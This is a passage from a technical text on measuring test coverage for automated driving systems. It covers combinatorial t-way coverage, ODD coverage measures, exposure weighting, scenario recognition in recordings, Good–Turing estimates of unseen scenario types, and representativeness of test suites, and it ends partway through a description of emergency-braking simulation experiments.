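| Light, road, age | 5 of 8 | 001, 100, 111 |
| Light, visibility, age | 6 of 8 | 001, 110 |
| Weather, road, visibility | 6 of 8 | 010, 101 |
| Weather, road, age | 5 of 8 | 010, 100, 111 |
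| Weather, visibility, age | 5 of 8 | 001, 010, 111 |
| Road, visibility, age | 6 of 8 | 010, 101 |

The 111 in the second row stands for night, rain and a hidden pedestrian. Tests 3 and 4 take place on a rainy night, test 2 has a hidden pedestrian at night, and test 5 has a hidden pedestrian in the rain. The suite therefore contains each pair of these conditions but never all three together, so a car that fails only when all three coincide would pass every test.

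Ten of the 80 triples consist only of harder values, and the suite contains five of them. The suite that IPOG built for the same model also has six tests and covers all pairs. Its 3-way coverage is 56/80, or 70%, whichever light the tester fills in for the last two tests. One of its tests has a hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, and the suite contains eight of the ten hardest triples if the tester sets both open entries to night. The two suites have almost the same 3-way coverage, but the IPOG suite is considerably more demanding.

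If one randomly chosen triple triggers a fault, the six-test suite has a 69% chance of containing that triple. The chance of exposing every fault falls quickly as the number of faults grows. For random tests, Kuhn and colleagues estimate this chance by raising the coverage to the power of the number of independent faults. For five faults that each need one particular triple, the estimate is 0.6875⁵, or about 15%.

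### How constraints change the score

Constraints remove combinations from the denominator. Suppose the modeller adds a constraint that no child steps out on a curve at night. This removes one triple, which the six-test suite does not contain, so 3-way coverage rises from 55/80 (68.8%) to 55/79 (69.6%) without a new test. The constraint is wrong because the event is rare but possible, and readers cannot detect this mistake from the score.

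A constraint can also lower the score. If the ODD excludes rain at night, this removes one pair and six triples, leaving 39 pairs and 74 triples. It also makes tests 3 and 4 invalid, and the other four tests cover only 31 of the 39 pairs (79%).

Forgetting a constraint instead makes 100% coverage impossible. In the small example from *ComOpT*, one of the 21 pairs is a left turn on a straight road. Without the rule that excludes this pair, even a suite that covers every feasible pair would reach only 20/21, or 95%, and the tester would look for a test that cannot exist.

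"Valid" also means more than "physically possible". Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, define valid combinations as those that the user's constraints keep as relevant to the test problem. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. When only a few seconds remain before the aircraft are closest, one that is far above or below can no longer become a threat, so they drop such combinations. Excluding everything infeasible or uncritical reduced the space, and so the denominator of the coverage measure, by roughly 60%.

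Excluding combinations raises the measured coverage of a suite that covers exactly the remaining 40% from 40% to 100%. This increase is reasonable here because the exclusions follow from the geometry of flight and Stefani and colleagues keep every combination whose relevance is uncertain. They would also allow engineers to exclude combinations with negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. For road traffic, few exclusions follow from physics alone, so an assessor should ask for the list of constraints along with the percentage.

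### Finer measures from NIST

A single percentage does not reveal whether the gaps are spread evenly or concentrated in a few groups of variables. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues therefore use several measures:

- Total t-way coverage is the share of valid combinations in the suite, as defined above.
- Simple t-way coverage is the share of groups of t variables for which the suite contains every valid combination.
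- (p, t)-completeness is the share of groups for which the suite contains at least a fraction p of the combinations.
- Minimum t-way coverage is the coverage of the worst group.

These measures apply to any list of tests, including one that an engineer wrote by hand. A common manual method is to start with an ordinary scenario and change one thing at a time, which testers call base-choice testing. In the five-variable model, this produces an easy scenario (00000) and five others with one harder value each (10000, 01000, 00100, 00010 and 00001). This suite also has six tests, so it makes a fair comparison:

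| Measure | Six-test suite, pairs | Six-test suite, triples | Base choice, pairs | Base choice, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total coverage | 100% | 68.75% | 75% | 50% |
| Simple coverage | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Completeness for p = 0.75 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Minimum coverage | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |

The pair coverage of the base-choice suite is 75%, 0% or 100%, depending on the definition. Simple coverage is the strictest because it counts a group of variables only if the suite contains every combination of their values. In the base-choice suite, every pair of variables lacks the combination of two harder values, so the suite never tests two difficulties at once.

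If a share Φ of the groups has full coverage and every other group has coverage of at least M, the total coverage is at least Φ + (1 − Φ)M. For the triples in the six-test suite, Φ is 0 and M is 62.5%, so the total coverage is at least 62.5%.

For base-choice testing with v values per variable, total t-way coverage is (1 + t(v − 1)) / v^t, regardless of the number of variables. With two values per variable, this is 75% for pairs and 50% for triples. With five values, it falls to 36% and 10%. A full covering array of strength t covers at least 1/v of the (t + 1)-way combinations. For two-valued variables, this minimum is half, and the six-test suite covers well over half.

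### Scoring suites after the fact

Calculating t-way coverage requires only the table of tests and the constraints, so the tests don't have to be run. A manufacturer with thousands of old scenarios can therefore find out which combinations they cover and add tests for the missing ones. NIST's free measurement tool measures the coverage, adds the tests, and flags tests that break a constraint.

Random test suites often achieve surprisingly high coverage. For ten variables with four values each, ACTS needed 30 tests to cover all pairs. In the comparison by Kuhn and colleagues, 30 random tests covered 86% of the pairs, but covering all of them took 145 random tests.

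NIST developed the measures for spacecraft software. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables. Engineers had designed the tests to check normal operation, faults and performance, not to cover combinations, but the tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98%. A large or established test set can still have low coverage. According to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, open-source tests for the cipher suites of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, contained less than half of the pairs and almost no triples.

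Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues suggest that testing at the next strength may not be worthwhile if the suite already covers more than 75% of the combinations at that strength. This is poor advice for driving systems unless someone also checks which combinations are missing. The six-test suite covers close to 75% of triples but misses half of the hardest ones.

### What "ODD coverage" can mean

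The draft UN regulation largely leaves it to manufacturers to define ODD coverage, and they could calculate it in very different ways. The most lenient measure is the share of ODD categories that appear in at least one test, which is t-way coverage with t = 1. In the five-variable model, the two tests 00000 and 11111 include all ten categories, so they give 100% coverage by this measure, but they cover only 50% of the pairs and 25% of the triples.

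Stefani and colleagues use the strictest version, in which t equals the number of parameters. They divide each parameter into bins and require at least one data point in every valid combination of bins across all parameters. By this measure, the six-test suite covers 6 of the 32 scenarios, or 19%. A manufacturer could truthfully report either 100% or 19% coverage of the modelled ODD for the same six tests, depending on the measure.

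The strict version can require a large number of tests. In the aviation example, the relative altitude has 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed has 32 and the time until the closest approach has 60, which gives 192,000 combinations for these three parameters alone. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work to check against the bins, but a driving simulator that needs a minute per test would take over four months to visit each combination once. The method also applies only to parameters with an order or a scale, which rules out a variable such as the type of junction.

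In return, it lists untested regions, which engineers can turn into new tests. It is also closer to what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for, which is evidence that no gaps remain within the ODD. EASA also wants the data to be representative, meaning they reflect real operation. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process in the literature that satisfies both requirements.

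All of these versions are limited to the ODD. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a vehicle must also handle the conditions it meets in service, which may differ from those it was designed for.

### Coverage of continuous ranges

For speeds and distances, a tester has to decide what counts as covering a range. Suppose the car's speed ranges from 30 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian's distance from 15 to 60 m, with each range split into three equal sub-ranges. Three tests, at 35 km/h and 20 m, 45 km/h and 35 m, and 55 km/h and 50 m, include every sub-range of both parameters but only three of the nine combinations. None of the tests has a fast car with a pedestrian close in front of it.

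Geometric measures avoid the bins. One uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the test points. Four tests at the corners of the speed and distance ranges score 100% because their hull fills the entire rectangle, even though no test lies in the middle. Another measure draws a ball around each test and adds up the volumes. Stefani and colleagues cite an evaluation by Hirschle and others, who found that this result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. Hirschle and others prefer to estimate how densely the points lie and look for sparse regions.

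Bin-based and geometric measures both detect differences that t-way coverage of abstract scenarios does not capture. *ComOpT*, for instance, ran each of 15 abstract scenarios in three concrete versions. The 30 extra runs used different speeds, positions or places on the map, but they could not raise the pair coverage.

### Weighting by how often conditions occur

Every measure so far gives a dry day on a straight road the same weight as a rainy night on a curve. *Operational Design Domain Driven Coverage for the Safety Argument* (2023) instead uses the probability distributions of the parameters, and Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, explain the calculation. They divide the range of each parameter into sections and choose one test value to represent each section. The section from a to b contributes the area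 under the probability density f between these limits:

P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫ f(x) dx, from a to b

If 30% of pedestrians step out between 15 and 25 m ahead of the car, a test that represents this range covers 30% of the distance parameter. The contributions of the individual parameters are combined into one value for each concrete scenario. These values are then added up for the logical scenario and finally for the operational design domain (ODD).

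A version for discrete values shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose 20% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, 10% in the rain and 20% on a curve, while 10% of the pedestrians are hidden and 20% are children. These figures are made up, and for simplicity the conditions are independent. The easy scenario 00000 then has a probability of 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.8 = 41.5%. Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios in each suite gives:

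| Suite | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Share of encounters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-test suite | 100% | 69% | 43% |
| Base choice | 75% | 50% | 82% |

The order reverses, and the base-choice suite now ranks higher because scenarios with a single difficulty are common. The six-test suite gets nearly all of its 43% from the easy scenario, and its other five tests together add 1.3 percentage points.

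Which ranking is better depends on what the figure is for. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that combinatorial suites give invalid results for machine-learning systems because they ignore how often each input occurs. His example is an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%, which both testers could have found by reweighting their results.

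Wiesbrock is right about estimates of a failure rate, but a tester can also use a covering array to look for unknown faults, and exposure weighting can be harmful there. With the made-up frequencies, only 0.2% of encounters involve night, rain and a hidden pedestrian. A suite could leave out all four scenarios with this combination and still cover 99.8% of encounters. It would pass one of the thresholds that Weissensteiner and Stettinger propose, 99.73%, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean.

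The weights also need data, and multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions can give badly wrong results. If few children are out after dark, multiplying the frequencies of "night" and "child" overstates how often the two occur together. Wiesbrock adds probabilities to an ontology to handle such dependencies. The modeller enters the frequency of each condition and describes the dependencies as functions, and an algorithm calculates a consistent joint distribution. His worked example is obstacle detection for automatic trains. Weissensteiner and Stettinger treat the parameters as independent in their explanation. Their process can restrict single parameters but not yet combinations of them, so it cannot apply constraints like those of a combinatorial input model.

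Another problem is that one test can represent any amount of probability. A single test at 37.5 m that represents all distances from 15 to 60 m covers 100% of them, and so do nine tests that each represent 5 m. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore add a second criterion, the variance within each section, which shows how finely the range was tested. If the distances are evenly distributed, the standard deviation is 13 m for the single test and 1.4 m for each of the nine.

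Achieved coverage depends on both which tests were run and how the system performed in them. A low figure can therefore result from a small test suite or from poor driving by the system, and a report should distinguish between these causes.

### Situation and behaviour coverage

T-way coverage counts every planned combination, even if the encounter never takes place because the car slows down early. Other measures use what happened in the simulation.

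In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compares several coverage measures. Situation coverage measures how many different situations the tests have generated. A situation includes the initial arrangement of the road users and the conditions for their behaviour at a particular moment. A pedestrian in front of a car travelling at 35 km/h and one in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h are therefore two situations, even if they come from the same abstract scenario. Behaviour coverage measures the range of behaviours in the tests. To measure it, Franco-Vivo also records the simulated pedestrians' actions, such as starting to cross, in relation to their surroundings.

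The experiment used a straight two-lane road, 99 m long, with one to five pedestrians. Some pedestrians moved at random, some crossed when the car came near, and others chose their actions by learning or planning. The most elaborate type tried to get close to the car. To keep its behaviour fairly realistic, it also tried to spend little time on the road and rarely change direction. Each set-up ran five times, with 100 tests per run. A test stopped and counted as interesting as soon as a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

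When there were few pedestrians, those with more decision-making ability achieved lower situation coverage. They produced interesting tests more often, so the tests ended sooner and fewer situations occurred. A tester who selected pedestrians by situation coverage alone would have chosen the ones that were worse at challenging the car. The stopping rule caused this effect, so it may not appear in a simulation that runs every test to the end.

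Franco-Vivo measured the behaviour of the pedestrians and ignored whether the car passed. *ComOpT* applies a similar idea to the tested car. It summarises each run as a sequence, such as "follow the lane, change to the right, follow the lane", and stores it. When it adds another vehicle to provoke a collision, it explores the new scenario further only if the car responds with a new sequence. This saves simulator time, but two lane changes count as the same behaviour even if one is smooth and the other misses a lorry by centimetres.

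Behaviour coverage has no natural denominator, because nobody can list everything a car or pedestrian might do. To report it as a percentage, someone must first write a list of behaviours, just as t-way coverage requires a list of values. Behaviour coverage also depends on the system under test, so a software update can change a suite's behaviour coverage without changing its t-way coverage.

### The same tests under a finer or coarser model

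Changing the granularity of the model can affect a coverage score more than adding many tests. Suppose the pedestrians in six tests step out at distances of 17, 22, 28, 36, 41 and 57 m. If the range is divided into three sub-ranges of 15 m, the tests cover 100% of it. If it is divided into nine sub-ranges of 5 m, the tests cover six, or 67%. With steps of 1 m, coverage falls to 13%.

Coverage of combinations is just as sensitive to how the modeller divides values. In the six-test suite, three tests take place in the rain. Suppose the rain was heavy in test 3 and light in tests 4 and 5, and the modeller now splits "rain" into these two values. The number of pairs rises from 40 to 48. Heavy rain occurs in only one test and therefore with only one type of road, one age and so on. The suite now covers 42 of the 48 pairs, so its score drops from 100% to 87.5%.

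Adding a variable can have the same effect. If the modeller adds oncoming traffic, with the values "none" and "present", and all six tests used "none", the suite covers 50 of 60 pairs, or 83%. The tests are no worse than before, but the lower figure is more informative because it reflects a gap that the old model could not represent.

This gives a manufacturer with a coverage target an awkward incentive to merge values, because merging takes less work than running more simulations. It also means scores from different models are not comparable. A suite with 87.5% coverage of a detailed model may well contain everything in another suite that covers 100% of a crude one.

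Coarsening can hide a gap even when the coverage percentage stays the same. Stefani and colleagues suggest grouping related parameters in large ODDs, for example the type and intensity of precipitation. Suppose a modeller similarly merges light and weather into one variable, "conditions", which is poor at night or in the rain and good otherwise. The model now has four variables and 32 triples, and the six-test suite covers 22 of them, which by coincidence is again 68.75%. But the list of gaps no longer includes a hidden pedestrian on a rainy night. That combination now counts as "poor conditions, hidden", which the suite covers with a dry night in test 2 and a rainy day in test 5. To catch such losses, Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting grouped values again and checking whether any new safety-critical behaviour appears.

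## Measuring coverage against real traffic

Coverage computed from an input model does not measure the model's completeness, meaning how much of what happens in real traffic it contains. When electric scooters appeared in cities, older models became less complete, but the coverage computed from them stayed the same.

Nobody has a list of everything that can happen in traffic, so completeness cannot be measured exactly. Researchers instead compare scenarios with recordings of real driving and use statistics to estimate what the recordings are missing.

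### Coverage of the ODD and coverage of the recordings

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, by de Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes two types of metric for scenarios that software has extracted from recordings. Type I measures how much of the ODD those scenarios cover, and Type II measures how much of the recorded driving those scenarios describe.

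For type I, de Gelder and colleagues sort the scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and attach tags, such as "lorry" or "slower vehicle". N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L. The coverage is then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n · number of tags · number of categories)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a tag and a category, and n is the number of examples required for each pair. Because of the minimum, extra examples of a common pair cannot make up for missing examples of a rare one. With n = 1, the metric resembles pair coverage, but it pairs tags only with categories and never with each other.

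The highD dataset contains drone recordings from six places on German motorways, with more than 40,000 km of driving. Treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the tested vehicle produced over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10 and, calculated from the published counts, 96.6% for n = 100. Almost all of the missing examples are lane changes by the tested vehicle while another vehicle drives alongside or also changes lanes, which are probably some of the harder situations in the data. None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light, so the 100% figure doesn't show whether the recordings cover different weather or lighting conditions.

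There are three type II metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Result for highD |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario | About 75% |
| Actor-based | Share of nearby vehicles that have a main role in at least one scenario | 100% for vehicles up to 10 m ahead in the same lane, less for larger areas |
| Actor-over-time-based | Average share of a vehicle's time nearby during which it has a main role | Almost the same for vehicles ahead in the same lane, slightly lower elsewhere |

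In the other 25% of moments, there was no other vehicle, or none that fitted any of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the time-based figure to 100%. A category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would do the same, though it describes almost nothing. False detections also raise the figure. Scoring well on both types is difficult because adding categories for rare events raises the type II score but creates more pairs of tag and category to fill for type I.

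Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, counted the scenes that their catalogue could not describe. They searched the Boston and Singapore recordings in nuPlan, a larger data set of real driving, for nine patterns, such as "on a roundabout" or "vehicle driving ahead". No pattern matched 1,618 of the 72,480 scenes in Boston (2.2%) or 5,457 of the 179,144 in Singapore (3.0%). In the one unmatched scene they show, the car seems to be in a car park. These shares understate the gaps in the catalogue, because a scene with a vending machine on a straight road would match "straight road" and count as known despite the vending machine.

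Braat and colleagues also checked whether coverage predicts a driving system's performance. They trained a path planner on the Singapore data and tested it on scenes from Boston. They gave each scene a high score if similar scenes were common in the training data and the scene was simple. The planner made smaller errors in scenes with higher scores, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the score accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the errors.

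### Recognising scenarios in recordings

All of these metrics need software that recognises scenarios in recordings. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines scenario features in temporal logic, which can describe changes over time. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. The features form a tree, much like a feature model, which allows a lane change only on a road with several lanes. Each combination of features that the tree allows is a scenario class, and coverage is the fraction of these classes that are observed.

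The method is meant for recorded test drives, but Schallau and colleagues tried it on simulated ones. They ran the CARLA simulator 100 times for five minutes, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and analysed every run from the viewpoint of each vehicle. This produced 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. The coverage depended on how much of the tree they used:

| Features | Coverage |
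|---|---|
| Roads and signs | 100% |
| Environment and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environments | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

Coverage falls when the tree combines more features, because traffic concentrates on a few combinations. When it combines roads, signs and other road users, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of the segments, and 160 others made up the rest.

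The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to inspect, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five. One pair was a yield sign and heavy traffic. The maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so a different map would do more to fill this gap than more hours of simulation.

The 26% figure is somewhat too low, because the tree also permits some combinations that cannot occur. It also depends on how scenarios are defined. A pedestrian counts as crossing only if they are at most 10 m ahead of the car at some moment, so an encounter in which the car stops 12 m short does not count toward coverage of pedestrian crossings.

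In this method, a class counts as covered after one occurrence. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead compared how often situations occur in simulated and real traffic. They used 2,050 scenes from CARLA and 17,000 from Argoverse 2, a data set recorded in six US cities. They turned each scene into a graph, with road users as nodes and edges for relations such as "following" or "oncoming". A program then searched the graphs for 18 small patterns. The differences were large:

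| Pattern | Share of Argoverse 2 scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lanes and exposes whatever is in front of it. The 0.3% corresponds to about six scenes. Under a metric that requires only one example, the pattern would count as covered despite this gap.

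Mühlenstädt and Bause also find gaps within patterns. They report a gap when a speed range contains at least 0.5% of the real vehicles in a given role, but the simulated share is less than 15% of the real share. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another in the neighbouring lane, CARLA had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 m/s (43 to 54 km/h), an ordinary city speed. Their figures for pairs of patterns are harder to interpret because they use names, such as "overtaking", that are not in their list of 18 patterns.

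The 18 patterns covered only 62% of the road users in the two data sets. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network that places similar graphs close together in a vector space, so that scenes can be compared without a list of patterns. A real scene with no simulated scene nearby would indicate a gap in coverage. They show examples of neighbouring scenes but do not calculate a coverage figure this way.

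Labelling time is another obstacle for a large fleet. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SCOUT* that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one short scene. They took 90,000 scenes from vehicles of the robotics company Nuro, and 68 types of conflict, such as turning across another car's path, from a US study of human drivers. They fine-tuned a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then used these labels to train SCOUT, a small network that works with features the car's perception software already computes.

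On 2,000 test scenes, the large model's average F1 score was 0.84 and SCOUT's was 0.80. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are correct with the share of actual conflicts that the model reports. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene instead of 69.4, so one graphics card could process all 90,000 scenes in about 8 days instead of 72. A mostly automated tool produced the reference labels that Yildiz and colleagues call human, so the scores measure agreement with that tool more than with people.

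SCOUT outputs labels, and someone still has to calculate coverage from them. An F1 score of 0.80 can be a serious problem in that calculation, because a single false label is enough to mark a type as covered. If a conflict never occurs but SCOUT wrongly labels one scene in 1,000 with it, the 90,000 scenes will contain 90 apparent examples. A person should therefore check at least the rare types.

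### Estimating what nobody has seen

A catalogue of scenario types may lack types that never occurred in the recordings. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for when to stop collecting data. It treats the question as a coupon collector's problem, which involves working out how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set at least once.

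Suppose there are N equally likely types and k of them have already occurred. The next observation is a new type with probability (N − k)/N, so the average wait for one is N/(N − k) observations. Adding up the waits gives the average number of observations needed to see every type once:

N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

If 100 scenario types are equally likely, it takes about 519 observations on average to see every type at least once. The first 50 types take about 69 observations and the last ten take about 293, so a collection that already contains 90 types can be expected to need more observations to find the last ten than it took to find the first 90.

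Scenario types are not equally likely in real traffic, and most of the observation time is spent waiting for the rarest ones. If a type has probability p, the chance that it is missing from S independent observations is (1 − p)^S. For a 95% chance of seeing it, S must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. A type that occurs once in 100,000 observations therefore needs about 300,000 observations, or 2,900 hours of driving at 35 seconds each, the average length of Schallau and colleagues' segments. A type that occurs once in ten million hours would need 30 million hours, so collecting scenarios this rare takes as much driving as demonstrating the EU's fatality target by driving alone.

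Hauer and colleagues sort R recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs. They add a hypothetical unseen type with a probability of their choice and reduce the other probabilities slightly so that the total remains 1. They then simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has occurred, and repeat this many times. S is the number of draws that is enough in 95% (or 99%) of the repetitions. If R is larger than S and no new type has turned up, they consider the list complete for types at least as common as the hypothetical one.

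They tried this on several distributions, including two fictional ones:

| Known types | Probability of the hypothetical type | S for 95% | S for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 motorway types, rarest 2.5% | 0.1% | 2,991 | 4,608 |
| 15 motorway types, rarest 2.5% | 0.01% | 29,966 | 45,930 |
| 15 motorway types, rarest 2.5% | 0.001% | 332,544 | 510,755 |
| 30 city types, rarest 0.01% | 0.1% | 46,007 | 62,250 |
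| 30 city types, rarest 0.01% | 0.01% | 47,876 | 63,862 |

The figure of 332,544 is about 11% too high; the formula gives 299,572. The known motorway types are so common that only the hypothetical type affects the result.

The rule has a flaw: the simulation continues until it has also found the rare known types, which don't need to be found again. For a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.1%, the city list therefore needs 15 times as many observations as the motorway list. The flaw makes the rule cautious. If a known type has occurred only once in R observations, its estimated probability is 1/R and S is at least about 3R, so the 95% rule cannot be satisfied until every known type has occurred more than three times.

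A list that satisfies the rule can still lack many types, because the rule applies to only one unseen type at a time. Suppose city traffic contains 50 further types, each with a probability of one in ten million. The chance that 50,000 observations include none of them is 78%, so the list could count as complete under the rule with all 50 missing.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, covers all unseen types together:

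probability that the next observation is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

If we remove one observation at random and its type occurred only once, that type does not appear among the remaining observations. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often a further observation will be of a new type. If 20 types have occurred once in 50,000 observations, the estimate is 0.04%, or one new type in 2,500 observations. At 35 seconds per observation, that is about one new type per 24 hours of continuous driving.

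The estimate does not measure how many types are missing or how dangerous they are. The 0.04% could come from one type or a thousand. If no type has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. In that case, engineers can freeze the list of known types and then record new data. If 50,000 new observations contain no type outside the list, the combined probability of all missing types is below 3/50,000, or 0.006%, with 95% confidence. This check is easier to explain than the simulation and also works when many rare types are missing.

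### When the estimates fail

The estimates all assume a fixed set of categories, but the choice of categories largely determines the result. The average number of observations needed to see every type is 1 if all traffic counts as a single type, 519 with 100 equally likely types, and 1,176 with 200.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, studied this trade-off with the highD recordings. They trained a neural network to group scenarios into a chosen number of categories and applied Hauer and colleagues' rule to the result. Using more categories makes each one more uniform, but some become rarer, so the rule requires more data. Their method can also miss new kinds of events, because the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category. To detect an event unlike anything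 in the training data, someone must also check how far it is from that category.

The formula also assumes that observations are independent, which consecutive minutes of driving are not. Suppose a type of scenario happens only in severe snowstorms, which occur on average once in ten million observations, and each storm produces 100 observations of it. The type then accounts for one observation in 100,000 on average, so the formula gives a 95% chance of seeing it within 300,000 observations. The actual chance is about 3%, because that is the chance that the recordings include a storm.

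The same problem affects large data sets with few separate drives. Schallau and colleagues' 1,104 hours come from 100 runs of five minutes, or just over eight hours of simulated traffic, and each run had a single, randomly chosen type of weather. The highD vehicles were recorded at only six places. Hauer and colleagues therefore require data from all the conditions in which the system will drive, but someone has to list those conditions first, and the list may be incomplete.

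The third assumption is that traffic does not change. Recordings from before electric scooters became common cannot show how often scooters cut across a junction, no matter how many hours were recorded. The results also do not carry over to another country. For example, drivers must keep right when possible on German motorways, but not in the US.

The frequencies also depend on the driver or driving system. Hauer and colleagues describe two versions of a driving system that reach the same gap between two cars. One moves into the gap, while the other stays in its lane because it keeps larger safety distances. Frequencies recorded with human drivers may therefore be wrong for an automated car, and they may change again with a software update.

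### Representative suites and covering suites

If a manufacturer wants to estimate an accident rate from its tests, finding every type is not enough. The suite also has to be representative, meaning that conditions occur in it about as often as on the road. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this with the total variation distance:

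D = ½ · Σ |πᵢ − θᵢ|

Here πᵢ is the share of combination i in the suite and θᵢ is its share in traffic. D is 0 if the two shares are equal for every combination and 1 if no combination occurs in both the suite and the traffic.

The traffic shares are uncertain, so the method starts with an assumed share yᵢ and updates it with data. If combination i occurs kᵢ times in n observations of traffic, the new estimate is

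θᵢ = (n₀ · yᵢ + kᵢ) / (n₀ + n)

where n₀ is the number of observations that the assumption is worth. Since nobody knows the right n₀, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range, from 5 to 20 in their example, and report an interval for D. A wide interval indicates that more traffic data are needed.

The paper's synthetic example has 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, and a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately contains too many of the harder conditions. The distance D comes out at 0.1% to 0.5%, which the paper interprets as highly representative. However, the observations of traffic appear to be the suite's own 1,600 scenarios. If so, D cannot exceed 20/1,620, or 1.2%, for any suite. Comparing the suite directly with the assumed traffic gives a distance of about 11%. The method is reasonable, but it needs traffic data that do not come from the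 suite.

A suite with high t-way coverage is usually far from representative. In the same example, a suite with one test for each of the 32 combinations would have full coverage at every strength, but its distance from the assumed traffic would be 29%. Driving on a motorway by day, in clear weather and light traffic, at speeds above 50 km/h, makes up 13% of the assumed traffic but would be only 3% of the tests.

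The conflict is stronger when difficult conditions are rarer. With the made-up frequencies used earlier for the five-variable model, the six-test suite has a distance of 82% from traffic, because five of its six tests together represent only 1.3% of encounters. A representative suite, however, can easily miss rare conditions. Only 1% of encounters involve a hidden pedestrian in the rain, so a suite would need 299 randomly chosen encounters to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

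A large enough suite can be representative and still include every combination. In the example with 1,600 scenarios, the rarest combination has a share of 0.8%, so a proportional suite would contain about 13 tests of it. But in the five-variable model, a hidden child on a curve on a rainy night occurs once in 12,500 encounters, so a proportional suite would need about that many tests to include it once.

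With a smaller budget, testers must choose between estimating a failure rate and looking for unknown faults. Reweighting a covering suite's results to match real traffic works only for scenarios in the suite, and the six-test suite leaves out 57% of encounters.

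## Experiments on whether covered combinations reveal failures

The argument for low strength rests on failures in ordinary software. Testers can check whether it holds for driving systems by running a covering array and other suites from the same input model on the same system, then comparing the failures. The suites should be the same size, because more tests find more failures regardless of what they cover. Each method also needs several suites, because a single suite can reveal or miss a rare failure by chance. The experiments on driving systems only partly meet these conditions.

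### Two emergency-braking prototypes

Klück and colleagues tested two prototypes of automatic emergency braking, AEB1 and AEB2, in an industrial simulator. Both have a module that detects objects ahead and a function that controls the brakes, but they are calibrated differently. All test suites came from their Euro NCAP input model, with up to three other vehicles, pedestrian 1 coming from the right and pedestrian 2 from the left.

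A tool based on IPOG generated the combinatorial suites. The pairwise suite (strength 2) has 978 tests and the three-way suite (strength 3) has 21,418. At one minute per test on one simulator, the pairwise suite takes about 16 hours and the three-way suite about 15 days. The other two methods produced ten suites of roughly 1,000 tests for each prototype.

For the random suites, Klück and colleagues drew a random value for every variable and removed the tests that broke a constraint. For the search-based suites, they used a genetic algorithm. It ran 40 random scenarios and scored each by its lowest time to collision (TTC). It then repeatedly picked three scenarios at random and kept the most dangerous one. It swapped road users between some of the selected scenarios or gave them new random values, and then repeated the cycle. Each search stopped after five generations, and six searches together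 made one suite.

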